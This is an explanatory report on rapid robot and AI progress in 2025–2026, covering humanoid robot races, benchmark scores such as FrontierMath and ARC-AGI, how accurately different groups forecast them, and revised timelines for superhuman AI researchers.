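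In 2021 Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, ran five kilometres outdoors using a policy trained this way. Jonathan Hurst, who helped create it, recalls in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that perhaps six people in robotics understood what this meant. His colleague Alan Fern thinks robots like Lightning probably use the same technique, and attributes the latest improvement to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". If Fern is right, the main idea had been public for five years, and the uncertainty was when somebody would spend enough money on a robot built to run.

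Much of that engineering went into cooling. Doubling an electric motor's turning force takes roughly twice the current and produces about four times the heat in its windings, because the heat grows with the square of the current. A 100-metre race ends before the motor gets too hot, but over 21 kilometres the heat can stop the robot. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, calls cooling the bottleneck for long runs. Honor cooled its robot by pumping liquid through it, using technology from its phones. China Today reports that liquid cooling lowered the temperature of the main joints in some robots from 70–80°C to about 60°C.

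The robots' bodies also changed. Lightning's legs are about 95 centimetres long, which Honor says it modelled on elite runners. Ding points out that the fastest robots had very large motors at the hips and knees but light shins and feet, which reduces the energy they lose each time a foot hits the ground. Teams also cut battery changes to less than ten seconds, without restarting the robot. Lightning covers about 70 metres in ten seconds.

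Honor's representative said after the race that the company had been making humanoid robots for only a year (iRunFar, 2026). A forecaster who studied the 2025 entrants would have left out Honor, which took the first three places in 2026. Stanford in 2005 and DeepMind in 2018 were also newcomers, so a forecast based only on existing competitors may be too low. The larger field probably mattered less. The best of 100 teams should beat the best of 20 even if robots don't improve, but Honor's robots were well ahead of the rest.

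Honor also entered a heavily funded industry. The Chinese government's policies for robot makers include subsidies and infrastructure projects, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half-marathon, showing rapid advances* (2026). E-Town has its own support programme and more than 300 companies working on robots and related technology. Commercial demand was also growing. The research firm IDC estimates in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) that companies shipped more than 18,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025.

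The finishing times are well documented. Robots carried radio chips that registered at mats along the course, and a judge followed each one in a golf cart. The organisers have an interest in making E-Town's robot industry look good, but they held the race in public and foreign news agencies covered it. The explanations for the times are less certain. Honor itself supplied the figure of one year for development and most of the design details, and the joint temperatures come from Chinese state media. The independent experts judged the robots as outside observers. Nobody has published a test of the same robot with and without liquid cooling, or with shorter legs, so we don't know how much each change contributed.

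### Fast robots that could not stop

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place from 22 to 26 August 2026, with 2,056 robots, about four times as many as in 2025. On the first day, two robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record, finishing in 9.39 and 9.47 seconds. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports a run of 8.86 seconds on 25 August and a winning time of 8.64 seconds in the final the next day. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, had taken two and a half times as long a year earlier. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots also beat the men's records for 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the high jump.

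Stopping was harder. Randolph reports in *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that most of the sprinters on the first day ran into the padded wall beyond the finish, and one caught fire. A robot in the weightlifting event crashed into the judges' table.

The robots were much slower over obstacles. Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* that the winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes and 11 seconds. That is about 1.6 metres per second, less than a seventh of the speed of the best sprinter and slower than the winner of the first half-marathon. A forecaster who used the sprint times to judge how well robots move in general would have been badly misled.

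Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, dismissed the 2026 half-marathon as "just a stupid publicity stunt". He argues that we can infer a lot about a person's balance, perception and resilience from their running a half-marathon, but we can't infer the same about a robot on a mapped course with a support crew. He would be impressed by a robot that ran safely in a crowd. Fern is milder, accepting that the self-navigating robots were autonomous for this task but comparing them to early cars that could only stay in their lane. He suggests a better test would be to put a robot in a crowded market it has never seen and ask it to get through without hitting anyone.

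Honor's engineers reply that the cooling and the sturdier structure could carry over to factory robots. This is plausible, because a robot that overheats can't work a full shift either. But these hardware improvements don't address the main obstacles to factory work. Experts told Reuters that industrial work requires skilled hands, perception of real surroundings and the ability to do more than a few repetitive tasks, none of which a road race tests. Hurst's company, Agility Robotics, has spent much of the past two years on getting one robot to work safely in a warehouse.

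Sales figures support the critics for now. IDC estimates that more than 85% of the humanoid robots deployed in 2025 went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours, while manufacturing and logistics had only early pilots. IDC expects factory use to grow quickly, but that forecast depends on skills that neither half-marathon measured.

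## AI tests that went from near zero to mostly solved, 2024 to 2026

A race like the Beijing half-marathon takes place once a year, but researchers can run a benchmark on a new AI model the day it comes out. Benchmarks can therefore show more precisely than contests when AI systems first succeeded at a task. On several well-known benchmarks, AI systems went from a few per cent of the marks to most of them in less than two years.

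| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | About 5%, mid-2024 | 87.5%, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder puzzles, contest entries) | 24%, 2025 | 91%, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 7.8%, earlier in 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, late 2024 | 94%, September 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, January 2025 | 74.2%, November 2026 |
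| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |

### What the tests ask

In ARC-AGI-1, a test the AI researcher François Chollet devised in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that links them, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles in 2024, though programs built specially for them did far better. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation.

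The foundation that runs the ARC Prize, a yearly contest on the puzzles, released a harder second version of them in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best contest score on this version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026. The winning programs can run offline, without the big companies' online models.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts an AI system into a small computer game without telling it the rules or the goal. The score compares the system's efficiency with that of a panel of people who played, so wasted moves lower it (Januschewsky, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, at a cost of $26,000.

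FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, consists of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that on 22 September the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved before.

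Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many academic fields. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Of these tests, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closest to ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent in the paper scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next-best models in its comparison. The test is not mostly solved, because the model still fell short on almost three in five projects.

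### What moved before the FrontierMath score

The first sign of the jump on FrontierMath came from easier mathematics tests. By September 2024, AI systems had scored about 95% on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, and come within a point of an olympiad gold medal. FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, appeared that November. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on it.

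The best FrontierMath score was 40.7% at the end of 2025. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* had 293 forecasters and resolved to no. Nine months later the best score was well above 85%.

A forecaster in December 2025 could have extended the trend, but in what units? Going from 2% to 12% is much harder than going from 45% to 55%, because it means solving six times as many problems. Todd says he did not fully appreciate this in his early forecasts. One remedy is to track the odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed:

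odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score as a fraction. At a score of 2% the odds are 0.02, and at 40.7% they are 0.69, about 34 times as high. The odds therefore grew about 31% a month over 13 months. If they kept growing at that rate for nine more months, they would reach 7.8, which is a score of 89%. Extending the percentage in a straight line would give 67%.

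The size of a jump depends on the starting point as much as on the units. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's public release of o3, which scored only about 10%.

| Starting point for the trend in odds | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2%, best score in November 2024 | 89% |
| About 25%, o3 as OpenAI announced it, December 2024 | 54% |
| About 10%, o3 as Epoch AI tested it, April 2025 | 84% |
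| Actual score | 94% |

The announced o3 result made progress in 2025 look slow. Forecasters who used only Epoch AI's own measurements would have been much closer, though still slightly too cautious.

### Contamination, tuning and tools

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers are in a model's training data. Outsiders had a concrete reason to worry about this with FrontierMath, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose either fact until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems or solutions. The gap between the two o3 scores doesn't prove that OpenAI broke that agreement, because the tests used different versions of the model, different selections of problems and probably different amounts of computation.

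Contamination can't explain the whole rise, because AI has also solved open problems, whose proofs no model could have memorised. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a newer test that also uses open problems. An AI system has to prove or disprove each of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, within a fixed budget for each.

The main complication with ARC-AGI-3 is the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the same model scored 62.7% with this harness and 99.9% with a different one, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. OpenAI advertised the higher score. A forecasting question about whether AI would pass 85% that month could have resolved either way, depending on which harness its rules specified.

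Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five of its published metrics after the launch. The title overstates the harness's role, since Astra scored eight times as high as OpenAI's previous model even with the standard harness.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also depend on tool use. A model that can search the web may find answers discussed there, so the 74.2% is not strictly comparable with the original 8%. Independent testing suggests that most of the gain is real. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured 68% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, on a refined version with 1,000 questions.

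The low starting score is also partly a result of how the questions were chosen. Phan and colleagues tried out candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. If the organisers test it once and keep only the questions it missed, it scores zero on those, but on a second attempt it would get about half of them right. The real filter used several models and was less crude, but a test built from questions that current AI fails will always make it look worse than it is.

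Companies also tune their models to prominent tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. High scores in one subject don't guarantee equal strength in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

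### Who forecast the scores well

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the best scores AI would reach in 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most found the survey through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
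|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These are good forecasts, and the FrontierMath one is nearly perfect. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. The group was much less accurate about revenue, predicting a combined annualised total of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

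A broader panel forecast benchmark scores less accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, which makes the five-year error look smaller.

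The panel's next miss is harder to excuse. In April and May 2026, it forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best system's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and all three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

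Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. The forecasts covered benchmarks, time horizons, revenue, use at work and mathematical discoveries. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers had underestimated it less. Company leaders came closest but were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

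This comparison is looser than a Brier score because company leaders mostly made public remarks on subjects they chose, while panel members had to answer fixed questions. But the direction of the errors is clear, and Todd's forecasts erred the same way. In August 2025 he forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more bullish than most, but the score passed his 2026 figure a year early. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether this would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one.

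The largest forecasting error was in mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Anthropic's Claude models helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

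### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research by 2027. In February 2026, its creators Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They had expected a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

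Some company leaders' forecasts missed by more. Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. The site picks the loudest predictions, so its list probably exaggerates how often such people are wrong. OpenAI also seems to have overestimated its revenue. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October report that the company's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

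### The new dates of November 2026

The AI Futures Project had been moving its forecast dates in small steps. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported forecasts that had hardly changed.

Twelve weeks later the forecasts changed sharply. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November they also gave a 35% to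 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They inferred from this that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. They then estimated the new date in several ways.

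| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Use only runs of the old model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The first date moves later if the model must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

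Lifland and colleagues had good reason to distrust their old model after seeing an event it had rated at under 4%, though they could not establish why it had failed. But their new dates depend heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the lower end would imply a much weaker effect from AI. Several of the methods also rely on what Anthropic or its staff report about their own work, so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks.

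The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave far later dates in the spring. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed and, if so, expected this in 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The panel's definition includes a cost limit and covers performance across nearly all non-physical jobs, so the two sets of dates refer to different things. Even so, the difference in definitions can't explain most of the gap, which is more than 20 years.

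### Test scores and economic effects

Although AI can now solve most of these tests, Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 37% of companies in its survey reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The AI Forecast Ledger links to a study in which programmers with AI agents wrote more code but did not finish more software, because people still had to review all of the code.

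Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that Astra's ARC-AGI results are impressive but denies that they prove general intelligence. He expects such models to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended work. Most of the tests in this section have checkable answers, so good scores on them are weak evidence against his view.

But customers evidently find the systems useful, even if few can yet see a difference in their profits. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

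The Remote Labor Index tests Marcus's objection more directly, because freelance clients want finished work. Its best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. FrontierMath's had risen from 2% to 40.7% in the same length of time a year earlier. If the index kept matching FrontierMath's rise, it would reach 94% in August 2027. The last gains will probably take longer, because people have to judge the work and developers can't train agents against automatic checks as easily. A forecaster might still give slightly better than even odds that an agent passes 80% by the end of 2027.
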